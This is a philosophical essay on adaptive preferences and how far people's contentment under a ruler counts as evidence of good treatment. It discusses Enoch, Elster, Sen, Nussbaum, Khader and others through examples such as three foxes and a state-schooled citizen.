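Enoch argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person helped to shape it in the appropriate way. He rejects the idea that the fault lies in the content of what people want. If someone used unjust methods to replace a person's cruel preferences with kind ones, the new preferences would be good but not fully that person's own. He also sees no failure of autonomy in a woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake out of pure love, in a society that neither expects nor encourages it. The starving woman in his main example differs because her society routinely wrongs her, and that wrong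 shaped what she wants. The fox escapes this criticism because he isn't a victim of injustice, but he would be open to it if the grapes had been rightfully his and Aesop had taken them away to get a story.

Enoch does not claim to have worked out what counts as "the appropriate way". Suppose kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with little in it but a piano. He comes to love playing, and goes on playing after his release. The kidnapping caused his love of the piano, but it seems odd to say that the love isn't his. Enoch's explanation is that the injustice of the man's confinement was incidental to that love. He relies on intuition here, and thinks people can often recognise such cases without a rule.

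Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious an injustice was, and the more it contributed to a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. People can also make a preference their own later, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its origin and still endorsing it.

Respect for a person's autonomy is ordinarily a strong reason not to interfere with her choices, but he thinks this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when injustice caused the preference behind the choice. He also warns that the history of a preference is never by itself a reason to interfere, that interference often does harm, and that a woman who has picked the best of several bad options is entitled to keep it. He adds that a state that has let the unjust conditions develop has failed her before any question of overriding her arises.

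Enoch's and Williams's tests can give different results for the same person, because the injustice that matters to Enoch may be committed by a landlord, a church or a family rather than the ruler. Suppose the starving woman approves of a newly elected government that had no part in the custom that starves her. Her preference for going hungry fails Enoch's test, but Williams's principle gives no reason to discount her approval, because the government did not produce it.

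One of Pettigrew's two objections to Enoch concerns a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prizes self-reliance. The man grudgingly joins an activist group because he can't stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, and over the years he comes to prefer acting with others, even to winning by himself. Oppression shaped this preference directly, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous. Enoch could reply that the man has made the preference his own. That seems true of this man, but it makes the test harder to apply, because an observer must then decide whether someone has adopted a preference or only got used to it.

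Pettigrew's other objection, which bears more directly on rulers, concerns a system designed to create exactly the preferences it then satisfies. The system offers women roles that reward caring for others and men roles that reward looking after themselves, and each sex comes to want what it gets. Pettigrew thinks that to decide whether the system is unjust, one partly has to know whether it satisfies people's sound preferences or only bad adaptive ones. But on Enoch's account, one can't know which preferences are bad without first knowing whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

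The circle can be broken if people can recognise some injustices without consulting anyone's preferences. Enoch expects that people can often rely on clear cases, and a law that forbids women to own land would be one. His test then works only for people who can agree on some of these cases beforehand, and he accepts that his account needs a theory of injustice. In a society as gentle as the one Pettigrew imagines, where nobody breaks any obvious rule, the test may give no answer.

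### Causes, teachers and tracing

The most common objection to all of these theories is that every preference has causes. Enoch agrees, and adds that people are unaware of many of them, but he denies that having causes makes a preference defective. If a woman likes opera because her grandmother took her every winter, none of the tests in this section gives a reason to distrust her preference. She knows why she likes opera and doesn't mind, her grandmother did not coerce her, and nobody wronged her.

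Good teaching is a harder case, because it also produces acceptance. Children leave school believing that the earth goes round the sun and that courts deserve respect, largely because a state obliged them to sit in a classroom. Gerald Dworkin posed the general problem of separating influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, without drawing up an arbitrary list. Colburn's partial answer is to ask whether the influence is covert. A geography teacher can explain exactly how she persuaded her pupils and they will believe her no less, whereas a hypnotist often can't explain his methods without weakening their effect.

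Another test is whether the teaching would have produced the same belief if the belief had been false. If astronomers found that the earth stood still, they would change the lessons. But if a ministry would have taught that the courts are fair whatever the courts did, the pupils' respect for the courts is no evidence of fairness, even if the courts happen to be fair. Williams makes a related point, that liberals value free speech in the first place because citizens need to know whether the state can justify its power. Where newspapers can report a corrupt judge, respect for judges has some chance of reflecting how judges behave.

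All of these tests are hard to apply because the causes of a preference are hard to trace. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA, describes a patient who consents to risky surgery because novels, films, television, political discussion, school lessons and her parents have always taught her that only productive lives are valuable. A surgeon might reasonably doubt that her consent is fully effective, but it would be very hard to say how far the school was responsible, and her parents presumably picked up the idea from the same sources. Enoch concedes that it can be hard to find out whether injustice helped cause a preference, and how much, and he recommends modesty. He adds that leaving things alone is not always safer when one is unsure.

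Researchers may be able to answer the question for a population when they can't answer it for a person. Suppose that 80 per cent of those who used a new state textbook approve of the government, against 60 per cent of otherwise similar people who used the old one, and that the new book turned nobody against the government. Then about 20 in every 100 people who used the new book, or a quarter of those who approve, do so because of it, though nobody could say which quarter. That may be enough for judging the ruler, which depends on how far the total of contented answers can be trusted and doesn't require telling any individual that her opinion isn't really hers.

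### Whether subordinates really believe it

The political scientist James Scott doubted that subordinate people are as deceived as theories of ideology assume. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described a Malaysian rice-growing village where he had lived in the late 1970s. Poor villagers there were respectful to rich farmers in public but mocked them in private, worked slowly and pilfered grain. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he used accounts of slaves, serfs and low-caste labourers to argue that this pattern is common. He used the term "public transcript" for what subordinates say in front of the powerful and "hidden transcript" for what they say among themselves.

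Scott distinguished a strong claim about false consciousness, that subordinates come to believe their position is just, from a weaker one, that they only come to see it as inevitable. He rejected the first and thought even the second was often mistaken, since serfs and slaves had no trouble imagining the social order turned upside down. If he is right, much of what observers take for adapted contentment is politeness or fear, and in those cases the speakers don't hold the beliefs whose origins observers try to explain.

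Scott's evidence is strongest for people who had somewhere to talk, such as slave quarters, taverns and fields out of the overseer's hearing. It shows that many people who seemed resigned were not, but it can't show how many of the silent ones agreed with those who left songs and jokes behind. Scott allowed that subordinates might really believe in the hierarchy in two situations: when many of them can expect to rise to the powerful position in time, as young men do where elders rule, and when the powerful isolate them from one another and watch them closely. An isolated wife may be nearer to the second situation than a field hand is, and a ruler who could monitor most conversations would put everyone in it.

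Scott's objection doesn't help a ruler's case, because a performance of loyalty isn't an endorsement either. It also suggests that before applying any test of origins, an investigator should find out whether people say the same things when the ruler can't hear them.

In discussing public debate, Elster mentions the idea that people who keep saying something they don't believe tend to come to believe it, because the gap between what they say and what they think is uncomfortable. Children who are made to recite a pledge every morning, for example, may in time come to mean it. Elster warns that this process doesn't tend to produce autonomous preferences.

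### Citizens whose state schooled them

Ana went to a state school, as the law required, and as an adult she sincerely approves of the government that ran it. She says so to her friends as well as to interviewers. How much her approval shows about the government depends on what kind of school it was, and three versions of the school illustrate how the tests differ.

In the first case, the lessons covered the government's failures as well as its successes, and pupils could argue with the teacher. In the second, the textbooks left out a famine the government had caused, and teachers presented them as the country's whole history. In the third, the state openly declared that schools exist to make loyal citizens. Everyone, including the pupils, knew the textbooks were one-sided, and no other kind of school was legal.

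| School | Would Ana's approval survive if she learned why she has it? | Did the state's coercive power produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open lessons | Probably, since there is little for her to discover | Only in the loose sense in which it also produced her spelling |
| Hidden omissions | Probably not | Yes, if she would have disapproved with a full history |
| Avowed loyalty lessons | Possibly, since she has always known about them | Yes, if she would not have approved without them |

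The first school is the political equivalent of the kidnapped pianist's room. The state made Ana attend, and there she learned to read the budget reports on which she bases her approval. State schooling helped her form her opinion, but she was not compelled to hold it, and she might as easily have used the same skill to reach a different one. Enoch would object only if compulsory schooling were itself an injustice, which few people believe.

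In the second school the two kinds of test agree, but an interviewer has to apply the first with care. If she tells Ana that the textbooks left out a famine, Ana may withdraw her approval because the famine shocks her. That would be a sensible response to news about the government's conduct, but it would not show what her earlier approval had depended on. The interviewer could separate the effect of the famine from the effect of the censorship by first telling Ana only that the ministry had removed unfavourable material. If Ana's approval falls at that point, it depended on her not knowing how she came by it.

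The tests give different results for the third school. Nothing about the lessons was hidden, so Colburn's criterion gives little reason to object. Ana may say that a country needs loyal citizens, that she is glad her school made her one, and that she wants the same for her children. She would pass Christman's condition too. But her belief that a country needs loyal citizens was the main thing the school taught, so she is in the position of Friedman's obedient wife, whose higher wishes came from the same upbringing as her lower ones. By Williams's principle, the state can't cite Ana's approval in its own defence if she approves because of the lessons it made compulsory.

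Enoch's verdict on the third school depends on whether loyalty lessons wrong the children. A liberal will probably think they do, and the ministry will not. An advantage of Williams's principle is that both sides could apply it without settling that dispute, because they would only have to agree on what the lessons did. The data on whether state schooling has such effects come later.

Williams's principle, as he words it, requires coercion. Suppose a government dropped the compulsory lessons and instead paid for popular television serials, which nobody has to watch, in which officials are always brave and honest. His principle would not obviously apply, but Colburn's criterion might, if the serials worked only on viewers who took them for plain entertainment. A cautious investigator would therefore use both tests.

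## Tests of what people would want with other options and more information

Counterfactual tests don't depend on tracing how a person came by a preference, but writers who use them often run together three questions:

1. Would she take the option if someone offered it to her now?
2. Would she want it if she knew that it existed and understood what having it would be like?
3. Would she want it if she had grown up with it?

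We can ask what people would want if they were offered another option, if they were better informed, or if they had been raised differently. These offer, information and upbringing questions can have different answers for the same person. A woman of fifty who never learned to read may say that she doesn't mind. If she were offered a free evening class, she might refuse because she works until dark and her eyes are weak. If she understood how often lenders cheat people who can't read what they sign, she might badly want to be able to read. If she had gone to school at six, she would almost certainly value reading, along with many other things she now never thinks about. Her government could truthfully report that she turned down the class, but that would answer only the offer question.

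### Offers and the freedom to refuse

In *Sour grapes*, Elster argues that necessity can't have shaped a person's want to do something if the person is free both to do it and not to do it. The fox wants to leave the grapes alone and is free to do so, but he fails this condition because he can't reach them and so isn't free to do otherwise. A fox who left ripe grapes within his reach would meet it. So would a man who says he is happy to live in his own country, if his government lets people emigrate.

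Elster needed the condition for a theory of freedom. If a person is free whenever nothing prevents him from doing what he wants, a prisoner can free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Elster instead measured a person's freedom by the number and importance of the things that he is free to do and also wants autonomously. On this measure, a want that the prisoner has adapted to his confinement adds nothing to his freedom.

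Elster's condition requires the person to know that she is free, since an option she wrongly believes is closed will shape her wants as a closed one would. It rules out only adaptation to necessity, not the other influences, such as conformity and habit, that he thought undermine autonomy.

Failing the condition doesn't prove adaptation either. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. When he wakes, he is delighted with the company and stays willingly, though he couldn't leave if he tried. His wish to stay has nothing to do with the lock. Similarly, a closed border doesn't show that people who say they want to stay have adapted, though it leaves their government without good evidence that they haven't.

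A government can supply evidence of what people would want with other options by issuing passports to anyone who asks and counting how many people leave. The count is weak evidence if applicants lose their jobs, if many people never hear of the change, or if, like the poor people Baber describes, they have learned to distrust such offers.

### Knowing what the alternative is like

Offering people an alternative tests their preferences only if they can recognise what is on offer. This requires option awareness, which means knowing that the alternative exists and understanding what living with it would be like. Sen's idea of positional objectivity helps explain how people can lack this awareness without being foolish or dishonest.

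Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, starts from the fact that what people observe depends on their position. The moon looks small from the earth. Anyone standing in the same place would confirm this, and it doesn't conflict with what astronomers know about the moon's mass. Sen calls such an observation positionally objective. He calls a view trans-positional if it comes from comparing and weighing observations from several positions. A person's position can include their schooling or state of mind as well as their location.

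In one of Sen's examples, a woman tosses a fair coin, looks at the result, and hides it under her palm. A man betting on the coin should treat heads and tails as equally likely, as should anyone else in his position, even though the woman knows which it is. Likewise, a tenant who has never heard of any other way of holding land may be judging her landlord as sensibly as her position allows.

Sen applied the idea to rural India, where researchers who gave questionnaires to women typically found no strong sense of inequality between the sexes. Some observers concluded that there was no real inequality, and even that raising the subject introduced an alien idea into a harmonious way of life. But death rates, literacy and diseases linked to poor nutrition showed that women were systematically worse off than men. Sen didn't treat the women's perception as accurate, but he took it seriously because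 many women shared it and he thought it helped to keep the inequality going.

How far a person's position excuses her error depends on how narrowly one describes the position. A terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun sees what others in his state might see, but a calm person in good light would have no such excuse. Sen makes the same point about societies that reserve skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills. If one describes a believer's schooling, conditioning and conformist temperament in enough detail, anyone who fits the description would share his belief. But living in such a society doesn't force anyone to hold the belief, and people there can consistently reject it. Since those who reject it share most of their neighbours' circumstances, an investigator can find out what they know that their neighbours don't, and whether the neighbours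 change their minds when they learn it.

Sen was concerned mainly with what people perceive and believe. Informed-desire theories apply a similar idea to what people want, and hold that a person's good is what she would want if she were suitably informed. These theories are appealing because uninformed wants can mislead. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that a thirsty man will stop wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would make them miserable.

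In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive or be produced by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts. Brandt thought that this would weaken desires that came from false beliefs, unrepresentative experiences or early deprivation, such as an excessive need for attention in someone whose parents ignored him. Adapted contentment poses the opposite problem, because deprivation has left some wants too weak or prevented them from forming. The desires that the therapy would produce are therefore the most relevant part of Brandt's definition here.

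Peter Railton proposed a different version in 1986. He argued that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller named Lonnie craves milk, although milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie fully understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. The informed Lonnie is advising his actual self, so he need not want the drink for himself. To apply this test to a contented population, an observer would have to work out whether informed versions of these people would advise them to accept the conditions they live in.

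### Growing up with the alternative

The upbringing question differs from the information question because it concerns someone with a different history. A teacher who offers the woman of fifty a class, or explains what reading is good for, leaves her with the same friends, memories and faith. If she had gone to school, she might have moved to a city, married someone else and lost her religion. That other woman's wants are weak evidence of what would be good for the actual woman, who has built her life around other things.

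Asking what people would want if they had been raised differently also casts doubt on almost every preference. Many devout Catholics would have been devout Muslims if their parents had been Muslim, but that is no reason to discount their wish to go to Mass. The question doesn't always have one answer, either. Whether a woman would have loved reading if she had gone to school depends on whether her teacher was kind or beat her.

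It is more useful for deciding what to offer children, who have not yet settled into a way of life. Breakey gives the example of a woman who gave up on a career and whose daughter might not have to. Suppose that a village school opened when one sister was twenty and the other was six. If the younger sisters in many such families came to value reading and the older ones did not, the government could not cite the older sisters' indifference as a reason for leaving other villages without schools.

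### Three foxes

Three foxes live near a farmer who grows grapes on a high trellis, and all three seem content without grapes. Ash tried to reach them last week, failed, and now calls them sour. Bramble used to love grapes but gave up on them years ago, and his tastes have changed permanently. Clay has spent his whole life in a walled yard and has never seen a grape.

Suppose the farmer takes down the wall and lowers a branch. Ash eats at once. Bramble sniffs the grapes and walks off, although he can reach them and remembers how they taste. Clay walks past because he doesn't know they are food. If the farmer then persuades each fox to taste one, Clay discovers he likes grapes and comes back for more, while Bramble still prefers beetles.

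| Fox | Takes grapes when the branch comes down? | Wants them after tasting one? | Would want them if he had grown up among low vines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Bramble | No | No | Probably |
| Clay | No | Yes | Probably |

The offer question detects only Ash's case. Information without an offer might not have changed his mind, because he would still have had a motive to think the grapes sour while they were out of reach. We need the information question to detect Clay's case. Unlike Aesop's fox, Clay never wanted grapes, so he had no desire to give up, but the farmer's wall explains his indifference just as well as the height of the trellis explains Ash's.

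Only the upbringing question detects Bramble, but it would also cast doubt on a fox who prefers herring because he grew up beside a harbour. Bramble is also a counterexample to Elster's condition as stated. Once the branch is down, he knows he is free to eat the grapes or leave them, but necessity shaped his preference. To exclude him, Elster would have to require that the freedom existed while the preference was forming, which would make the condition a test of the preference's history.

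The farmer cannot defend himself by citing Ash's and Clay's contentment. Bramble no longer likes grapes, so the farmer does him no harm now by keeping the branch high, and an observer would be wrong to pity him for his diet. But Bramble spent years wanting grapes that the farmer kept from him, and his present calm is no evidence that the farmer treated him well during those years.

### Whether one person can grasp all the alternatives

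Full-information theories, the most ambitious kind of informed-desire theory, rely on someone who understands every life that a person could lead. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls this figure the Ideal Advisor and argues that it can't fill that role. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, separates two objections.

One objection concerns authority. What is good for a person has to connect with something she cares about, and she may not care what her Advisor, the informed version of herself, wants. If she criticises her friends bluntly, her Advisor would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if she has no empathy herself, the Advisor's kind wishes may not move her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers a labourer whose informed self loves mathematics. It is hard to see why that alone should make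 mathematics good for the labourer as he is.

Rosati's other objection is that no single person could fully appreciate very different lives. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, means choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An Advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no stable personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is puzzling but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

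David Sobel made a related argument in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which Gwern reconstructs in *Against utilitarianism*. If the informed self has to live each possible life to know what it is like, it could remember them all. But then the later lives would differ from the originals, because a person who remembers a hundred careers can't experience a narrow life as someone does who knows nothing else. If it instead forgot each life before starting the next, it would judge each from a different standpoint, and the judgements might conflict, with no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". This is a particular problem for judging people like Clay, because ignorance of the alternatives is part of what their contented lives are like.

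Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard that no moral theory could meet. Gwern also cites two defences of less demanding judges. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life by knowing facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Some lives may still be impossible to rank against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences that stay incomplete however much a person reflects, as when she can't say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. But people can still make easier comparisons, such as ranking clean water above dirty water, even if they can't rank a monk's life against a general's.

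Norlin and Murphy both point out that these objections threaten theories that require full information, but may not apply to a theory that requires only that a person know as much about her options as she can. Applying such a test to the women of Andhra Pradesh would mean finding out whether they wanted clean water once they understood that it was possible and what difference it would make. Nobody would have to imagine them having lived every possible life. The objections are much harder to answer when a ruler or a critic claims to know which of two whole ways of life people would choose.

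Gwern also quotes a more basic objection that Enoch raised in 2005. People have a reason to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's information makes sense if her wants are evidence of what is good for her whether or not she wants it. Many informed-desire theorists deny that wants are evidence of this kind. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a view on which a thing is valuable for a person because her idealised self values it. Enoch asks why the idealised self should have that power when the actual one does not. The objection doesn't affect investigators who treat informed wants only as better evidence than uninformed ones, but they must accept that what is good for a person doesn't depend on her wants, even informed ones.

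### Experiences that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. Her best-known example is a person who could become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and say they love it, but no human can know what it is like, and becoming a vampire also changes a person's tastes. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining how each outcome would be for them and picking the one they prefer, and that at most they can decide whether they want to find out who they would become.

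This limits what describing an alternative can achieve. A woman who has always lived in a closed religious community might read a great deal about life outside and still not know what it would be like for her. If she left, she might come to judge both lives by new values. The problem matters less for clean water, which people can understand and want without changing their values.

Paul's problem is also more serious for the woman than for a researcher. The woman has to decide about her own life, and Paul thinks she gives up something important if she simply follows statistics about other people. A researcher who wants to know whether the community's leaders treat its members well can interview a hundred women who left.

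But approval after a transformation isn't decisive either, as the vampire example shows. A government that sent dissidents to re-education camps could collect sincere letters of thanks from those who came out, and the letters would not show that the camps had done them good. So people's later judgements don't deserve more weight than their earlier ones merely because they came later. A more formal version of this problem arises with AI systems that influence the people who rate them.

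### The better-off have adapted too

A girl who grows up with a school and a choice of careers comes to want them partly because she had them. If her wants also depend on her options, it is unclear why they should be used to correct the wants of a girl who grew up without either, and each girl might pity the other. Marsh made a similar point about people who doubt that disabled people are happy, and it also applies to the imaginary better-off self in the upbringing question.

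If people's wants always adapted completely to their options, everyone would be satisfied with whatever life she had. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes* concludes that a theory on which people should satisfy wants would then give them no guidance, since anything they did would satisfy those wants.

Researchers can check whether adaptation is that complete by asking people who have lived in both conditions. Suppose that 100 people move from villages without piped water to villages with it, and another 100 move the other way. If people simply came to prefer whatever they had, most people in both groups would eventually prefer their new village. If 85 of those who gained piped water want to stay and 80 of those who lost it want to go back, adaptation alone can't explain the result, since both groups had the chance to adapt. The comparison would be fairest if a flood or a lottery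 had decided who moved, because people who choose to move usually expect to like the place they are going to. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill similarly left the comparison of two pleasures to people who had experienced both.

The two sides are also unequal when one person has all the other's options and more. Suppose two women walk to work and say they like walking, but only one owns a car. Only the car owner could have driven, so only she meets Elster's condition. This is a reason to give her preference more weight as evidence, and it doesn't depend on her being richer or on an observer's opinion of cars.

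One upbringing rarely includes everything another offers. Someone who grows up choosing among careers and faiths can't also grow up with the settled certainty of a village where nobody chooses. The symmetry objection therefore succeeds here. Even if a villager would have preferred the other life had she grown up with it, she isn't necessarily wrong to be content with her own.

### Stricter tests and the danger of paternalism

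Qizilbash (2009), in *Well-Being, Preference Formation and the Danger of Paternalism*, warns against responding to adaptation with stricter conditions on when satisfying a desire counts towards a person's well-being. He thinks this adds to the worry that governments will override what people actually want and restrict them for their own good. Almost everyone knows of some alternative to their present life, but far fewer people understand several alternatives in detail, and nobody has the full and vivid information that the most demanding theories require. Each added condition rules out more of people's actual wants and gives officials more room to decide what people would want.

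In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore their actual wishes and oppress them in the name of those selves. Tests of what people would want with more information make this claim easy to phrase. A government that floods a valley for a dam can tell the farmers it evicts that they would agree if they understood the national interest. Critics who use the same reasoning to discount people's contentment need to explain why the government may not use it to discount people's anger.

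They can answer that doubting someone's report of satisfaction is different from overriding their wishes. An observer can refuse to count Clay's contentment in the farmer's favour without forcing grapes on him. A steward who relies on what people would want if they knew more can tell them more and see what they then want. Qizilbash notes that Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both turn to democratic deliberation for help with adaptation. Deliberation lets people hear about alternatives from one another and reach their own verdict, but its results depend on their freedom to speak and to learn, both of which a ruler may control.

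Opening an option is not always practical. A poor government can't build a railway to every village just to find out whether the villagers would use it, but it can look at similar villages that already have one. It can also tell people about an option without providing it, as some of the experiments on access to information described later do. In each case, the evidence comes from people's own responses rather than the government's guesses.

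## Tests that compare people's lives with a standard of flourishing

Investigators can also compare a person's contentment with the life she leads. In a flourishing test, they find out, for example, whether she has enough to eat, can read, and can go out without fear of attack. They don't have to reconstruct how she formed her preferences or work out what she would want in other conditions, but they do need a standard of flourishing and must be able to explain where it came from.

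### Why Sen and Nussbaum look at capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum both judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do or be. Capabilities differ from resources because people need different amounts of resources to reach the same level of capability. In Sen's best-known example, a person in a wheelchair needs more money than other people to get around as easily. Nussbaum adds in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that the reason is social, namely a lack of ramps and of buses with lifts. Capabilities also differ from what people actually do. For example, a rich man who fasts may eat as little as a destitute man, but only the rich man could eat more.

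The case for capabilities is partly that satisfaction misleads, as it does with Sen's contented poor man, and partly that some failures matter whether or not anyone minds them. Nussbaum says that even if someone could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, their satisfaction wouldn't settle whether their lives were good. She thinks men have often adapted women in this way. John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that other slave-owners relied on fear, but that men wanted willing obedience from women and used education to get it. Nussbaum's claim about satisfaction rests on intuition, and someone who believes that only how a life feels matters can reject it.

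In Nussbaum's account, what people want when they are informed, unafraid and respected as equals helps to confirm the standard but doesn't settle it. She rejects the view that every existing preference counts equally, because it implies that the women of Andhra Pradesh didn't need clean water as long as they didn't ask for it. She also rejects the view, which she calls platonism, that people's wants have no bearing on what is good, because it ignores how pleased those women were afterwards.

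She acknowledges a difficulty with this. If governments shape desires, any government could justify itself by pointing to desires it had formed. She replies that culture can blunt people's desires for food, health, security and mobility but can't remove them. She quotes the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument will convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. Her reply is convincing for hunger but less so for political freedom, because a person may go without freedom for a lifetime and feel nothing comparable to hunger.

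### Nussbaum's cases and her list

The women Nussbaum describes had accepted their circumstances to different degrees. Vasanti always thought the beatings were bad, but didn't think they violated her rights. Jayamma accepted unequal pay at the brick kiln, and didn't object when her husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children and do all the housework. But she fiercely defended her own bodily integrity. The women of Andhra Pradesh didn't think it bad that their village lacked electricity, teachers and buses.

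Nussbaum uses these cases to distinguish between seeing that one's situation is bad and seeing that one has a right to something better. Vasanti had recognized the first but not the second. Surveys about rulers can mislead when respondents lack either kind of awareness. A woman who thinks that violence is simply part of marriage may tell an interviewer that she is miserable and still have no complaint against the police, because it hasn't occurred to her that they owe her protection.

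Baber thinks that Nussbaum misread Jayamma, who may have wanted better work all along. An investigator using a flourishing test doesn't have to decide which of them is right, because the kiln's wage records would show that women earned less for heavier work, whatever Jayamma thought about it.

To say which shortfalls matter, Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

1. living a life of normal length
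2. bodily health, including nutrition and shelter
3. bodily integrity, including safety from violence and choice in reproduction
4. use of the senses, imagination and thought, which requires an adequate education
5. emotional attachment
6. practical reason, meaning the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life
7. affiliation with others, on terms of equal dignity
8. living in relation to animals and nature
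9. play
10. control over one's environment, both political (taking part in decisions) and material (holding property and seeking work on equal terms)

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that a society, however rich, isn't fully just until every citizen reaches some threshold on all ten central capabilities. Sen's comparisons can show that one country does better than another on schooling, but not whether either does enough. Nussbaum also forbids trade-offs below the threshold, so a government can't make up for violence against women by building excellent schools. Jayamma's pay fails to meet the requirements of equal terms at work and of affiliation, which includes freedom from sex discrimination.

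Nussbaum also writes that a habituated preference not to have an item on the list carries no weight in choosing basic principles, while an equally habituated preference to have it does. So if one woman was raised to think that girls need to read and another was raised just as unreflectively to think that they don't, only the first woman's view counts. This is reasonable if the list is right, but if an item is wrong, this way of treating preferences won't correct it.

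### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader gives a more systematic definition in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which the philosopher Ann Cudd reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader is concerned with what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences, which meet three conditions:

1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
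2. She formed it in conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. Others believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had better conditions.

Most ordinary adjustments don't count as adaptive preferences on this test, because the preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing. Someone who gives up hope of singing opera can still flourish, and Aesop's fox can flourish without the grapes unless he needs them to stay healthy. A mother's settled preference for eating last and least does count if it leaves her malnourished.

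The requirement about conditions excludes people who harm themselves in comfortable circumstances, such as a wealthy man who takes up a dangerous sport. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference because she doesn't want to portray deprived people as mere victims of their circumstances. An investigator therefore only has to establish what the conditions were, which is usually much easier than tracing causes. But the definition may include a preference that the person would have formed in better conditions too.

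The requirement that she might change her mind guards against that. A monk who began fasting in a poor village might, after thinking hard about it, keep fasting in a rich one. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Robeyns quotes, Khader words this condition differently, as a preference that "we do not think a person would have formed" in good conditions. The two wordings can lead to different conclusions. A woman of seventy who has eaten last all her life may refuse to change now, even when there is plenty of food, though she would never have formed the habit in a household where everyone ate together. Whether she might change matters when deciding whether to try to persuade her, but what she would have wanted in better conditions matters more when judging those who governed her when she was young.

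*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) discusses an awkward case for any such definition, in which some poor women still preferred subordination to men after receiving small loans that were supposed to empower them. The essay argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains these women's preferences, and turns to recognition theory, which emphasises people's need for others to acknowledge them. Khader could fairly answer that a loan is not the same as good conditions, and she criticises microcredit projects that bring women an income but leave husbands free to prey on them. But if every preference that persists is taken as proof that conditions are still not good enough, no evidence could ever show that a preference was the woman's settled view.

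### Why Khader looks for harm and not for a lack of autonomy

Many writers, including Elster, define the troubling preferences as ones that fall short of autonomy. Khader objects partly because such definitions pick out the wrong people. In one of her examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and might endanger her income and physical safety. She has weighed the risks and isn't confused about what she wants. Khader also thinks that deprived people usually fail to want what is good for them only in some matters, as Jayamma did, and that someone who hopes to help them can start from what they already stand up for.

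Khader's other reason is practical. She argues in her chapter for Drydyk and Keleher's *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019) that calling adaptive preferences a deficit of autonomy is especially likely to encourage people to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. An aid worker who has decided that a woman's choices aren't really hers has little reason to ask her opinion, while one who has decided only that she is underfed can ask her why and what she would like to do about it.

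Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what these preferences are from premises about how it would be good to treat people. A woman may lack autonomy even if telling her so would harm her. This is a good objection to part of Khader's argument, but it doesn't affect the HIV case, where the woman doesn't fit the description. Cudd also asks why anyone would call a rational choice under bad conditions an adaptive preference, since nothing is wrong with the preference itself. The label matters little for judging a ruler, because the woman's options are bad whether or not her preference is classified as adaptive.

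Khader makes room for different cultures by keeping her idea of flourishing vague and minimal. People who disagree about the best life may still agree that hunger and untreated disease are bad. An outsider who suspects a harmful preference first finds out how it affects the person's flourishing, then discusses it with her, and together they look for a remedy that fits her values. Khader calls this deliberative perfectionism. In philosophy, "perfectionism" means basing policy on a view of the good life. More cultures will accept a standard that demands less, but it will support fewer complaints against a ruler who provides the minimum.

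### Who decides what flourishing is

Alison Jaggar, in *Reasoning About Well-being* (2006), objects to how Nussbaum justifies her list. Nussbaum relies on considered intuitions about human dignity and on agreement among people whose desires are suitably informed. Jaggar argues that this protects too little against the biases of whoever runs the procedure. Philosophers who can dismiss dissent as uninformed will tend to find agreement, and they usually have more money, education and power than the people whose lives they assess.

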